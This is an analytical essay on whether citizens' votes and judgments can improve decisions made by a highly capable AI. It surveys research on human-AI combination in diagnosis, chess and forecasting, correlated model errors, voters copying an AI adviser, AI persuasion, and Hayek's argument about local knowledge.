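We can collect a person's and an AI's answers separately and combine them by a fixed rule, instead of giving the person the last word. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, compared the two designs on ten datasets containing over 41,000 human judgments on matters such as skin cancer, faked videos and whether an offender would be rearrested. Under their rule, a person and the AI answer independently. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person breaks the tie without seeing the AI's answer. On a yes-or-no question, this gives the same result as a majority vote among the AI and two people.

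The rule beat AI advice on all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points overall. Berger and colleagues calculated this by combining answers people had already given, and did not try the rule on live cases. People given advice were reluctant to change their minds. When the AI disagreed with them and was right, they adopted its answer only 34% of the time, while an independent tie-breaker agreed with it 71% of the time. When the AI disagreed and was wrong, they kept their own correct answer 80% of the time, while the tie-breaker sided with them only 47% of the time.

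On these averages, the person and the AI disagree in about 34 of every 100 cases, and the AI is right in 21 of those. People who get the AI's advice and can overrule it end up right in about 17 or 18 of the 34. The tie-breaker is right in about 21, the same number as always siding with the AI. Independent votes did better than letting people overrule the AI, but on average they did no better than the AI alone, although they beat it on some datasets.

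A majority vote does worse as the gap between people and the AI widens. In the data on fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 87% of the time and people 51%. By Berger and colleagues' formula, which assumes independent errors, a vote between that AI and two such people would be right only about 70% of the time. If the AI were right 99.9% of the time and each person 90%, the vote would be right about 99.0% of the time and make ten times as many mistakes as the AI alone. The log-odds weights avoid this as long as they are updated when the AI improves. In the second example, the AI's weight of 6.91 exceeds the two people's combined 4.39, so they cannot outvote it.

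### When doctors improved every model

The best evidence that weaker people can improve a stronger machine comes from medicine. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) used 2,133 written case descriptions from an online platform for doctors, with 40,762 diagnoses by physicians. Five large language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, diagnosed the same cases, and four of them outperformed the average physician.

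Each model listed its five most likely diagnoses in order, and physicians gave either a single diagnosis or a ranked list. Software matched different names for the same disease. A diagnosis scored 1 for first place, 1/2 for second place, and so on. Each score was then multiplied by a weight for its source. Zöller and colleagues set the weights using one fifth of the cases and tested them on the rest.

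Adding a single physician improved every model, and adding more improved it further. The models left the correct diagnosis off their lists in 34% to 54% of cases, and in 30% to 38% of those cases an individual physician had listed it. So in at least one case in ten, a physician of average skill supplied a correct answer that the model had missed. When a physician and a model were both wrong, they seldom named the same wrong disease, whereas two models did so more often.

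A less accurate physician can improve a model's diagnosis, despite the apparent conflict with the rule that the better of two judges should decide, because a ranked list contains more information than a single vote. Suppose a model ranks pneumonia first and a blood clot second, while a physician names only the clot. If the two are weighted equally, and a first choice earns one point and a second choice half a point, the clot wins by 1.5 to 1. The physician has turned the model's second choice into the winner. Because there are tens of thousands of possible diseases, judges who are wrong tend to name different ones, so the correct diagnosis collects more support. This can't happen with only two options, since everyone who is wrong picks the same one.

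Under the same scoring, the physician would lose influence as the model's weight grew. If the model's weight is more than twice the physician's, pneumonia stays first, because the physician's full point counts for less than the half point by which the model favors pneumonia over its second choice. The physician could then add a diagnosis to the list but could not change the one at the top. In the study, physicians improved the best model least. Zöller and colleagues expect smaller gains in ordinary practice too, since the platform's editors may have chosen cases for their educational interest. The models they tested came out in 2023 and early 2024 and missed the correct diagnosis at least a third of the time, so people had much more to add than they would to a superintelligent decision-maker.

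### Chess after the machines won

Chess has a longer record of people working with machines that beat them. IBM's Deep Blue defeated world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. The next year, Kasparov played Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in a match where both could consult a computer. In a 2010 essay in the New York Review of Books, Kasparov described a 2005 tournament open to any mix of people and machines. Two American amateurs with three computers won, ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. Kasparov credited the amateurs' skill at directing the machines and thought that a good process had mattered more than strong players or strong hardware.

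For some years after the best human player lost to a machine, people could still make machines stronger. In Kasparov's account, people supplied the long-term plans and computers the exact calculation, which worked because the machines were weak planners. Chess programs are much stronger now, and we can't tell from the 2005 result whether anybody could still improve one. But the result does show that it would be rash to infer from a machine's first victory that people have nothing left to add, and that it is more useful to measure how long a particular weakness of the machine lasts.

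### Forecasting

Forecasting is the closest of these tasks to political judgment, because choosing a policy involves predicting its effects. Forecasters estimate the probability of an event, such as a party winning an election, and are scored once the outcome is known. The forecasting platform Metaculus has run a series of tournaments in which a team of AI forecasters, or bots, answers the same questions as a team of professionals. Each team usually submits the median of its members' forecasts. The table combines Metaculus's latest result with the earlier ones listed in *AI forecasting in 2026*. A score below zero means the professionals were more accurate.

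| Tournament | Bots' average score against professionals | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | −4.9 to 2.4 |

The bots had nearly caught up with the professionals by spring 2026, when ten professionals and ten leading bots answered the same 99 questions. Nine of the ten professionals still individually scored higher than every bot.

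A few months later, a bot won the seasonal Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines, for the first time. According to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, AI systems finished first, second and fifth on 5 September 2026, and people finished third and fourth. The winning bot's developer had spent under 150 hours on it. But the people who enter the Cup are not necessarily the world's best forecasters, and its questions run for only four months. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with one of the competing AI firms, calls such tournaments "exhibition results", though he now thinks human judgment is easier to replace than he once did. People often rely on judgment because a full analysis would take them a week, and an AI can do it in half an hour.

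The benchmark ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) reports that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters in accuracy. But the institute last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and had to adjust statistically for the different questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that those superforecasters worked largely alone, and that teams do better when they discuss and update their forecasts. Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it sells human forecasts, but the institute itself acknowledges that the old baseline is a problem.

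A stronger objection is that on some ForecastBench questions, forecasters receive the current price on a prediction market, where people bet on events. Good Judgment notes that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line* that none of the 527 forecasters tested by 11 August, including the superforecasters' median, reliably beat the price they were given. A market price pools the judgments of many traders, most of whom were presumably human until recently. An AI that starts from the price is already using the crowd, so its success on these questions doesn't show that it could do without one.

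### Mixed forecasts

A model that forecasts better than people could still improve by using their forecasts, but the tournaments only test whether it forecasts better. There is less evidence on combining people and models, and it is mixed. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) summarises two studies that found a benefit. Schoenegger and colleagues (2024) found that language models' forecasts became 17% to 28% more accurate when the models saw the median human forecast. Abels and Lenaerts (2025) found that mixed groups of 2 to 16 outperformed groups made only of people or only of models. But *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) reports a tournament on business ventures in which combining the best human expert with the best model gave a correlation of 0.67 with the outcomes, lower than the model's own. Every larger combination also did worse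 than the best model alone.

Whether a plain average helps depends on how much the forecasts differ. Forecasters are often compared by their Brier scores, the average squared difference between the probability they gave and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower is better. Page's Diversity Prediction Theorem implies that averaging two forecasters beats the better one only if the gap between their Brier scores is less than half the average squared difference between their forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reports that in an earlier round of ForecastBench, superforecasters scored 0.081 and GPT-4.5 scored 0.101. With that gap of 0.02, averaging the two would have beaten the superforecasters only if their forecasts typically differed by more than 20 percentage points.

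The roles may now be reversing, with people as the weaker forecaster. A weighted average can still use their forecasts while giving them less influence than a plain average would. Suppose that whenever people put an event 10 points higher than the AI does, it happens 2 points more often than the AI said. The best pooled forecast then moves a fifth of the way towards the people. If the event happens exactly as often as the AI said, the people's forecast should get no weight, however good it is. Researchers can test this redundancy condition by checking whether people's disagreements with the AI predict its errors. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, makes the related point that a weaker forecaster whose errors are unrelated to the others' can add more than a stronger one who repeats them.

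Almost all of these mixtures are calculated from answers given separately, whereas Landemore's citizens talk before they vote. Mixed groups that talk are rare in this research. In one experiment from *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, people entered a chat room that showed arguments two language models had written earlier, and nobody told them what sort of partner they had. This is very different from a citizens' assembly with an AI among its members.

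Policy choices also call for a harder kind of forecast than most tournaments do. A government deciding whether to cut police funding needs to know how the cut would affect crime. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested such conditional questions about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. The experts consulted expected gradual improvement and thought the systems were still behind the top superforecasters. These questions are also hard to score. If the government cuts the funding, we can count the crimes that follow, but we can't observe how many there would have been without the cut.

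## Must the diversity come from people, and would people keep it?

Physicians improved every language model in the diagnosis study partly because they made different mistakes from the models. That is a reason to add a participant who makes different mistakes, but the participant could be another machine. Landemore says the easiest way to get people who think differently is to let more people in, but running a second AI system is easier still. In the four-state example, the AI that gets stuck at b needs only Solver 2's help, and nothing in Hong and Page's model requires Solver 2 to be human.

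Romaniega argues that all the theorems Landemore uses assume some ability in the group's members. He therefore rewrites her argument from numbers to recommend including everyone above a certain level of ability, instead of everyone. A capable AI would meet that threshold more easily than many voters would.

### What makes AI systems differ

AI systems differ because developers train them on different text, build them with different sizes and architectures, and adjust them differently after training. Even a single language model can answer the same question differently a second time, because it assigns a probability to each possible next word and usually draws one at random using those probabilities.

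A copy of one of Hong and Page's solvers adds nothing, because it always moves from a given state to the same place as the original. A copy of a language model can add something, because the model's answers to the same question can vary. Suppose a model answers a particular yes-or-no question correctly 60% of the time. If we ask it nine times, the majority answer is right 73% of the time. But if it answers another question correctly only 40% of the time, the majority of nine is right 27% of the time. Asking repeatedly reduces the effect of random errors but makes systematic errors more frequent, as adding voters does in the competence-sensitive jury theorem.

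Copies can also work from different information. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) used one AI model with three different sets of inputs to classify the speakers at city council meetings. The three versions were right 84.7%, 85.2% and 86.7% of the time, and their majority vote was right 87.7% of the time. If their errors had been independent, the vote would have been right about 94% of the time, so the different inputs produced only about an eighth of the possible gain over the best version.

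*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) models how shared causes of error limit the accuracy of a group of AIs. Whether an AI gets a question right depends partly on chance specific to that AI and partly on a factor that affects every AI alike, such as a misleading phrase in the question. If each AI is right 90% of the time and the shared factor accounts for half of the variation, the vote of even an unlimited number of AIs is right only 96.5% of the time. If the shared factor accounts for four fifths, the limit is 92.4%, and if it accounts for everything, the vote is no better than one AI.

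### Crowds of AI forecasters

An early test of an AI crowd came from Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues (2024), in *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*. They put 31 yes-or-no questions from a Metaculus tournament to twelve language models from companies in six countries. They asked each model three times and took the median of all the answers. The AI crowd's Brier score was 0.20, and the median forecast of the tournament's 925 human participants scored 0.19. (Somebody who always says 50% scores 0.25.)

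The difference between the two crowds was not statistically significant, but with so few questions, the test could only rule out a gap larger than 0.08. That is more than the gap between the AI crowd's score and the score from always forecasting 50%. GPT-4 alone scored 0.15, better than the crowd it belonged to, though this could be luck. The models also shared a bias toward forecasting too high, averaging 57% when only 45% of the events happened.

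Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, repeated the exercise with fifteen newer models and better safeguards. Models can score well on old questions because the outcomes were in their training data, so he tested the pooled forecasts on 94 questions settled only after every model's training had ended. The plain average of the fifteen scored 0.313, worse than always forecasting 50%. A formula that weighted each model based on 160 earlier questions scored 0.241. It tended to give more weight to models whose errors were unrelated to the others', regardless of their accuracy, and it gave nine models negative weights.

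Douven takes this as evidence that the benefit of pooling comes from unrelated errors. That may be right, but the evidence is slight. With only fifteen models, the 0.48 correlation between a model's weight and the independence of its errors could be chance. Some of the improvement may also come from more cautious forecasts. One formula Douven found, which uses only two of the models, scored 0.243 and can never give a probability below 27% or above 73%. Traders on Manifold, a play-money prediction market, were far more accurate than the models. Even when Douven took the market price from the date a model's training ended, the model's Brier score was on average almost twice the market's.

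### How often AI systems make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. On a public leaderboard with 71 models and 14,042 questions, the two models' wrong answers matched 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. On another with 349 models and 12,032 questions, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices.

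Models from the same developer made more of the same mistakes, but so did more accurate models, even when they had different developers and architectures. On the leaderboard with 71 models, having the same developer raised a pair's agreement by about 2 percentage points, while a one-standard-deviation increase in one model's accuracy raised it by more than 5.

If this pattern continues, very capable AIs will be poor at catching one another's errors. However, the pattern may be less worrying than it looks. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some wrong answers are closer to the truth than others, and better models may choose those more often. A mistake in the answer key would also make the best models seem to share an error when they agree on the right answer.

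They also simulated a job market in which each firm interviews the quarter of applicants it rates highest. If 20 firms judged at random, about one applicant in 300 would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen AI model, about one in five got none. Some of these people may have been unsuitable for the job, but a rejected applicant clearly couldn't count on the next firm's AI to rate them differently. Among the firms that used AI, those using the latest models were best at hiring strong applicants, even though those models' judgments were more alike than those of randomly chosen models.

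Shared mistakes can make a vote among AIs worse than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the best of fifteen models was right 90.5% of the time and the majority vote 84.3%, although for 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the correct answer. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of AI judges also did worse than its best member, because the weaker judges' votes mostly repeated one another. By the formula in *Odds Law*, nine voters count as two independent ones if the correlation between any two is about 0.44.

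### Mixed groups of AI models

Other experiments did find gains from mixing models. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) reports that, on a test of formal logic, a mixed group beat the strongest single model by up to 14 percentage points, while extra copies of one model soon stopped helping. *Which Models Work Well Together?* (2026) describes a method that chooses models partly for how little their errors overlap, and the resulting teams did better than teams chosen for quality alone.

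But mixing models does not reliably improve results. In *M3MAD-Bench* (2026), mixed groups that debated a question usually did better than groups made only of the worst model and worse than groups made only of the best. *PACE* (2026) revisits an earlier study that mixed two models, in which the mixture beat the better model under three ways of organising the debate and lost to it under a fourth. The results were most extreme in *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), where groups of ten discussed hard arithmetic problems. Groups of Qwen scored 58.8% and groups of Llama 39.3%, but groups with five of each scored 33.7%. But groups that mixed Llama with Ministral, which scored 20.7% on its own, reached 62.0%.

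Part of the explanation may be that a varied group has more answers to choose from and can choose badly. *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026) reports that mixing models produced more distinct first answers. This raised the groups' average improvement but made them worse at keeping their best member's answer. *When Agents Disagree* (2026) applies the same idea to Hong and Page's claim, deriving a threshold for how well a group can pick out its best answer. Diversity helps above the threshold and hurts below it. In the paper's experiments, picking one answer beat blending them on all 42 tasks, and the blended answers lost to a single model more than 80% of the time.

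Hong and Page's teams gain because their members build on one another's solutions, but there is less evidence that AI groups do this. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026), teams of three small models debated for three rounds. On general-knowledge questions, the weaker teams often beat their best member by at least 10 points. In those cases, however, the benefit came from mixing the models rather than from debate, since a vote over nine separate answers from the same models did slightly better, with an average gain of 16.4 points against 13.5 for the debates.

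So a group of AIs can supply some of the diversity that Hong and Page's argument needs, although today's models are more alike than their number suggests. For now, people may be the better source. Kim and colleagues cite a study by Wenger and Kenett, who found that language models' answers to creative tasks resembled one another much more than people's did. The diagnosis study also supports this.

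But that is a fact about current systems, and a developer who wanted AIs with different blind spots could try to build them. Even if people remain the better source of diversity, a government could consult a few hundred people who think differently from the AI and then let the AI decide. Landemore needs diversity to justify giving everyone a say, but it only justifies including whoever adds the most.

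### When voters copy an adviser

People also have to remain diverse, and they might not if they all consulted the same AI before voting. *When Diversity in Voting Trumps Ability* (Karge, 2025) studies this problem with the opinion-leader model, in which each voter copies the leader with probability π and otherwise judges alone. The leader doesn't vote, so it could be an AI.

If voters have a competence of 0.55 and more than one in eleven of them copy the AI, a large electorate is only as reliable as the AI. Suppose 1,100 citizens must choose between two options and the AI favours the wrong one. If 100 of them copy it, the other 1,000 divide 550 to 450 on average in favour of the right option. The 100 copied votes bring the wrong option up to 550 as well, so the result is a tie.

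Karge gives the general condition. Let Δp be the margin by which a voter who judges alone is more likely to choose the correct option than a wrong one, which is 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10 here. A large crowd can correct a mistaken leader only if

π < Δp / (1 + Δp)

which is 0.10/1.10, or about 0.09, in this example.

| Competence of each voter | Largest share who can copy a mistaken leader |
|---|---|
| 0.51 | 2.0% |
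| 0.55 | 9.1% |
| 0.60 | 16.7% |
| 0.70 | 28.6% |
| 0.90 | 44.4% |

Smaller crowds lose their ability to correct the leader more gradually as copying increases. With 1,001 voters of competence 0.55, the majority overcomes a mistaken leader about 92% of the time if 5% copy, and about 2% of the time if 15% do. It makes little difference who copies. Karge shows that his guarantee depends only on the average probability of copying, so 10% of voters always copying the AI does as much damage as everyone copying it one time in ten.

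Very large electorates of barely competent voters are the most vulnerable to copying. Karge imagines 500,000 voters who are each right 50.5% of the time. If they voted independently, the majority would almost never be wrong. If each has a 1% chance of copying a leader who is also right 50.5% of the time, his formula guarantees only a 50.6% chance of a correct result. That is a worst case, and the actual chance is about 74%. When the leader is wrong, the votes are almost exactly tied.

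A majority in favour of the AI's advice is therefore weak evidence that the advice is good, but the size of the majority can still help. Suppose exactly 20% of voters copy the AI and the rest have a competence of 0.55. Good advice will get about 64% of the vote and mistaken advice about 56%. An official who knew this could follow the advice only when it got more than 60%, and with a thousand voters, this rule would almost always be right. But the official would have to know how many people had copied. At 30%, mistaken advice would get 61.5% of the vote and be followed, while at 10%, good advice would get 59.5% and be rejected.

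### How much competence is independence worth?

Karge also asks when a more diverse group beats a more competent one. By "diverse" he means only that its members copy the leader less often. Suppose two groups are the same size and start with the same values of π and Δp. We raise the first group's margin Δp by λ and lower the second group's probability of copying by ε. The second group then does at least as well if

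ε ≥ λ(1 − π) / (1 + Δp)

In the example Karge plots, voters start with a margin of 0.5 and copy the leader 20% of the time. Raising the margin to 0.6 helps as much as reducing the copying rate by 0.1 × 0.8/1.5, or about 0.053. A group with a margin of 0.5 that copies less than about 14.7% of the time therefore does better than a group with a margin of 0.6 that copies 20% of the time.

Karge derives this threshold for a leader who is always wrong, so it has limited application to a very good AI. If the AI errs once in a thousand decisions, the formula applies only to that one decision. In the other 999, each person who copies the AI makes a correct result more likely.

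Karge's notion of diversity is also much thinner than Landemore's. Voters who all think alike but never copy the leader count as diverse, and voters with very different backgrounds don't if they all consult the same AI.

### Would people follow an AI when it is wrong?

Nobody has measured π for citizens who consult an AI, but there is good evidence that AI can change people's minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes with a person or an AI that was trying to persuade them, and rated it again. Competitive debaters, including four world champions, moved opinions 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral topic did. The AI moved opinions 4.6 points more than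 the debaters did, although the debaters had chosen the issues and spent about eight hours preparing.

The AI seems to have won by supplying more information. It made about 37 checkable claims in each conversation. When the researchers limited it to the length and speed of human messages, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had practised against it. But inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones, and participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up barely correlated with how many of the partner's claims were false (0.05). This supports the assumption in Karge's model that followers copy the leader whether or not the leader is right.

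Among participants who had opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person. These figures are far above Karge's 9%, but they measure something different, and some of these people might have changed their answers anyway. The researchers had also told the AI to argue for one side. An AI that set out the evidence for both sides might make voters more competent instead of making them copy its view.

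Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. An election is therefore more exposed to millions of people asking an AI the night before they vote than to one conversation months earlier. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that influence could pass to the companies that build such systems, since they can decide which positions their models will argue for. Those companies would then share the opinion leader's role.

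### Do people's ideas become more alike?

People might become more alike without copying any particular answer. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) summarises several studies in which people who wrote with AI ended up with similar styles, even when they used models from different companies. It also cites research in which students who enjoyed writing tended to add their own thinking to the AI's text, while those who struggled were more likely to adopt it wholesale. If voters behave like these students, the people least sure of their own judgment will do most of the copying.

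Similar wording doesn't prove similar thinking, however. Burtch (2026) makes this objection in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* and tests it on programs that people submitted to data-science contests between 2019 and mid-2026. As AI assistants spread, the programs became more alike on the surface. For example, more contestants used 42 as the starting number for their random processes. But their approaches to the problems did not converge.

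This is encouraging for Hong and Page's kind of diversity, which depends on how people search for solutions, not how they describe them. But contestants have a strong reason to look for an approach nobody else has tried, because only the best entries win, while voters get no prize for an unusual opinion.

### Several advisers instead of one

Citizens might consult different AIs, which would help if the AIs made different mistakes. Suppose 10% of voters copy one AI, 10% copy another, and the rest have a competence of 0.55. If only one AI is wrong, the correct option wins with 54% of the vote. If both are wrong, it loses with 44%. If each AI errs independently once in a thousand decisions, both are wrong once in a million. If the second AI is wrong in half the cases where the first is, both are wrong once in 2,000. On a yes-or-no question, two wrong AIs must give the same answer, so voters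 could not detect the error by comparing them.

Seeing AIs disagree can make people reconsider, but only up to a point. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), people made predictions, saw the answers of several AIs and could then revise their predictions. With three AIs, they usually became more accurate, whether or not the AIs agreed. With five AIs split almost evenly, their accuracy did not improve significantly on any task.

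Officials could also collect people's votes before publishing the AI's advice, much as Berger and colleagues kept the AI's answer from their tie-breakers. This would protect the vote as an independent check, but people couldn't learn from the advice before voting. The rule would also be hard to enforce if most voters had an AI on their phones.

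## What do citizens know that a superintelligent decider would lack?

Even if people vote before hearing the AI's advice, their votes can't improve its decision unless they contain information it lacks. Epistemic democrats have long argued that no single judge could know everything the public knows, because knowledge of particular circumstances, skills and interests is dispersed among many people, none of whom has all of it.

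Aristotle said that a dinner guest judges a feast better than the cook does, and that the person who lives in a house judges it better than the builder. In *The Public and Its Problems* (1927), Dewey uses a similar example to argue that experts need the public's help. The person who wears a shoe knows best that it pinches and where, even if the shoemaker knows best how to fix it. In these examples, ordinary people have authority over something quite narrow. They can tell that the soup is too salty or that the shoe pinches without knowing how to cook or make shoes.

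Elizabeth Anderson's *The Epistemology of Democracy* (2006) develops Dewey's view of democracy as a kind of experiment, in which a society tries a policy, learns from the people it affects and changes course. She prefers this model to the Condorcet jury theorem and Hong and Page's theorem because it explains the value of three features of democracy that the theorems handle badly: the diversity of participants, the mixture of discussion and voting, and feedback through elections and protests. In her case study, community forestry groups in South Asia learned less than they could have because they suppressed women's participation.

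A superintelligent decider could copy some of this without holding elections. It could try a policy, ask people how they were affected, and revise it. How much it would learn depends on what kind of knowledge people have and whether they can pass it on.

### Hayek's argument is not about voting

The economist Friedrich Hayek gave the best-known reason to think that citizens often know things a central decider doesn't. *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (Hayek 1945) argues against central planning. If a planner had all the relevant information, including what people wanted, finding the best use of resources would be a problem of pure logic, but no single mind ever has that information. Hayek grants that a panel of well-chosen experts may command the best scientific knowledge, but says it lacks knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as that a machine is standing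 idle or that a cargo ship is about to sail half empty.

Hayek thought that statistics could not convey local knowledge to a planner, because they lump together things that differ in location and quality, and those differences may matter to the decision. Local knowledge also goes out of date quickly. So he would leave decisions to the "man on the spot", who can learn from prices what is happening elsewhere. If a source of tin fails, the price rises, and manufacturers all over the world use less tin without needing to know why.

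This is an argument for letting many people make their own decisions, whereas a majority vote, like a planner, produces one decision for everybody. A shipper can use what he knows about a half-empty ship because he decides what goes on it, but he would have only one vote if a thousand people chose the cargo together.

Suppose 1,001 people vote between two options. One of them knows which is right, and each of the others votes by tossing a coin. Her vote changes the result only when the others split evenly, which happens about 2.5% of the time, so the majority is right about 51.3% of the time. If she decided alone, the choice would always be right.

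Hayek's argument therefore supports democracy only where democratic governments leave more decisions to people with local knowledge than their rivals would. A superintelligent decider could also do this, settling only the few questions that need a single answer and leaving shippers to decide how to fill their ships.

Some questions need a single answer. Suppose a superintelligent decider must choose where a town of 10,000 people on a tidal river will build a flood barrier, either upstream at the old bridge or downstream at the harbour mouth. The residents have four kinds of knowledge that might bear on the choice: local circumstances, tacit skill, how each site would affect their own lives, and aims they have yet to form.

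### Local circumstances

An old, unmapped drain runs under the harbour car park. If the barrier were at the bridge, a very high tide would push water through the drain into the streets behind the barrier. A shopkeeper has twice seen water come up there.

The AI could find the drain by surveying the ground with radar, putting sensors in the streets, or searching old insurance claims for flooded cellars. Surveying every street would be expensive, and the AI can't search efficiently for a problem it has no reason to suspect. But it could ask all 10,000 residents where they have seen water. A human planner could never hold that many conversations and read them all closely, but a very capable AI could do so easily. Once it knows about the drain, it can add a valve to the plan.

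Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI undermines Hayek's claim that such knowledge can't reach the centre, because it turns local knowledge into data that people can copy and move, and lets one decision-maker process far more of that data. They point to Walmart, which in 1987 began linking its stores to headquarters by satellite so that central managers could see each store's sales and decide what it would stock. In the 1980s, the bakery chain Mrs. Fields Cookies used software to tell its shops when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples.

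Their model has a headquarters and two local managers, who might run two cafés in a chain. Coordinating both cafés from headquarters multiplies the value of each manager's extra effort by λ. But a manager who owns her café works harder, because she keeps some of the benefit even if she falls out with headquarters. Let α be the fraction of her effort's value that she could still produce alone. Central ownership is then certain to be more efficient if

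λ > 1 + 3α

If α is 0.2, for example, coordination has to raise the value of effort by more than 60%. This result assumes that headquarters can use what the managers know. If the managers can't pass on that knowledge, owning a second café adds nothing without its manager, the gain from coordination disappears, and the managers should own the cafés. This is Hayek's conclusion, but AI may be making that knowledge transferable.

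The model also covers the planner's limited attention. With N cafés, of which headquarters can keep track of only K, and assuming that the managers are all alike, the condition becomes

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N+1)/(N−1))

With 100 cafés and α at 0.2, a headquarters needs λ to be above 12 if it can follow ten of them, but only above 1.2 if it can follow all 100.

The algebra is sound, but it doesn't establish that AI can extract local knowledge, the premise that matters for the flood barrier. The evidence for that premise comes mostly from shops, where the till records nearly everything headquarters wants to know, whereas an unmapped drain leaves no such record. The model also implies that a café manager who no longer decides anything has less reason to learn her neighbourhood's tastes. Residents who no longer decide anything may likewise pay less attention to where the water comes up.

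Brynjolfsson and Hitzig quote Hayek as saying that a person's unique information is useful only if the decisions that depend on it "are left to him", but his sentence continues, "or are made with his active coöperation". So Hayek allowed for a central decision-maker who gets people's help. He doubted that this could work across a whole economy, but AI might make it much easier.

In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, the economist Avi Goldfarb replies that AI could also decentralize decisions, and he doubts that a model of firms can support sweeping conclusions about Hayek and socialism. He points out that headquarters has know-how of its own, in marketing and supply chains for instance, and that a restaurant owner with a capable AI could forecast demand without belonging to a chain. A small town could benefit in the same way if an AI gave its council the flood modelling that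 once required a national agency. This would be a reason to let the town choose its own flood barrier, but it wouldn't settle whether the residents or the town's AI should choose it.

### Skill that people can't put into words

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote that "we know more than we can tell". Cyclists, for example, keep their balance without being able to explain how. The economist David Autor calls this Polanyi's paradox. Autor (2024) contrasts such tacit knowledge with the rules that older computer programs could follow.

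The political scientist James C. Scott made tacit knowledge central to his criticism of planners in *Seeing Like a State* (1998). He argued that states simplify what they govern to count and tax it, and in doing so destroy practical know-how that they can't see. German foresters, for instance, replaced mixed woodland with rows of a single species. The first crop grew well, but later ones sickened because the foresters had cleared away the undergrowth and wildlife that kept the soil healthy.

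In the town, the woman who works the old sluice gate can tell from its sound that debris is about to jam it. She couldn't write down how she knows, but the AI could learn from her by fitting microphones to the gate and recording what she hears and does over several winters. *Transformative AI and Firms* (Talamàs 2026) treats such learning as what makes AI a new kind of automation, since earlier machines could do only work that people could turn into explicit rules. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig likewise describe systems that learn from recordings of experts at work.

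Rare events are harder. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig concede that machines trained on past data can fail in unusual situations, although they expect this weakness to shrink. The gatekeeper may have worked through just two great floods, which isn't many recordings to learn from. (It isn't much experience for her either.)

Some skilled knowledge also doesn't exist until somebody acts. If the barrier narrows the harbour mouth, the fishing crews may not know whether they can bring their boats in during a gale until they try. The AI could watch them in a simulator, but it would learn little from a questionnaire or a ballot.

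Tacit skill is hard to use in democratic deliberation, because people who can't explain what they know can't easily persuade a meeting. Voting helps in one respect, because nobody has to defend a vote. If nearly all the fishing crews voted against the harbour mouth because it felt wrong, the AI would have good reason to investigate. But in a secret ballot their few dozen votes would be mixed with thousands of others, and the AI wouldn't notice the pattern. The town would do better to consult the crews separately, and to let the gatekeeper decide when to close the gate during a storm.

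### How a policy affects people's lives

The case for voting is stronger in Dewey's shoe example, because voters are reporting how a policy affects them. Suppose the harbour mouth would leave 60% of residents better off than the bridge would, and each resident judges their own case correctly 80% of the time. The expected vote for the harbour mouth is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 56%, so among 10,000 voters it would almost certainly win. Voters can choose the better option for most residents without understanding tides, as long as they judge their own case correctly more often than not and the winners and losers are equally good at it.

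A scare campaign could upset that balance. If only 70% of those who would benefit realised it, while 90% of those who would lose did, the harbour mouth would get 46% of the vote (0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.1) and lose. If voters recognise their interests as well as they do in the original example, a random sample of 1,000 residents would find the right majority more than 99.9% of the time, so for this purpose the AI needs to hear from only a sample of them.

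A majority vote also ignores how much each person gains or loses. Suppose the choice of site affects only three people. Building at the harbour mouth instead of the bridge would be worth $50,000 to a hotel owner and cost two fishers $20,000 each, a net gain of $10,000. The fishers outvote the hotel owner two to one, so the town builds the barrier at the worse site.

An AI could ask people how much they stand to lose and add up the answers, but that would give them a reason to exaggerate. If one fisher exaggerates their loss to $40,000, the claimed losses total $60,000 and the AI chooses the bridge. In a vote between two sites, however, a self-interested voter can never gain by voting for the site they like less.

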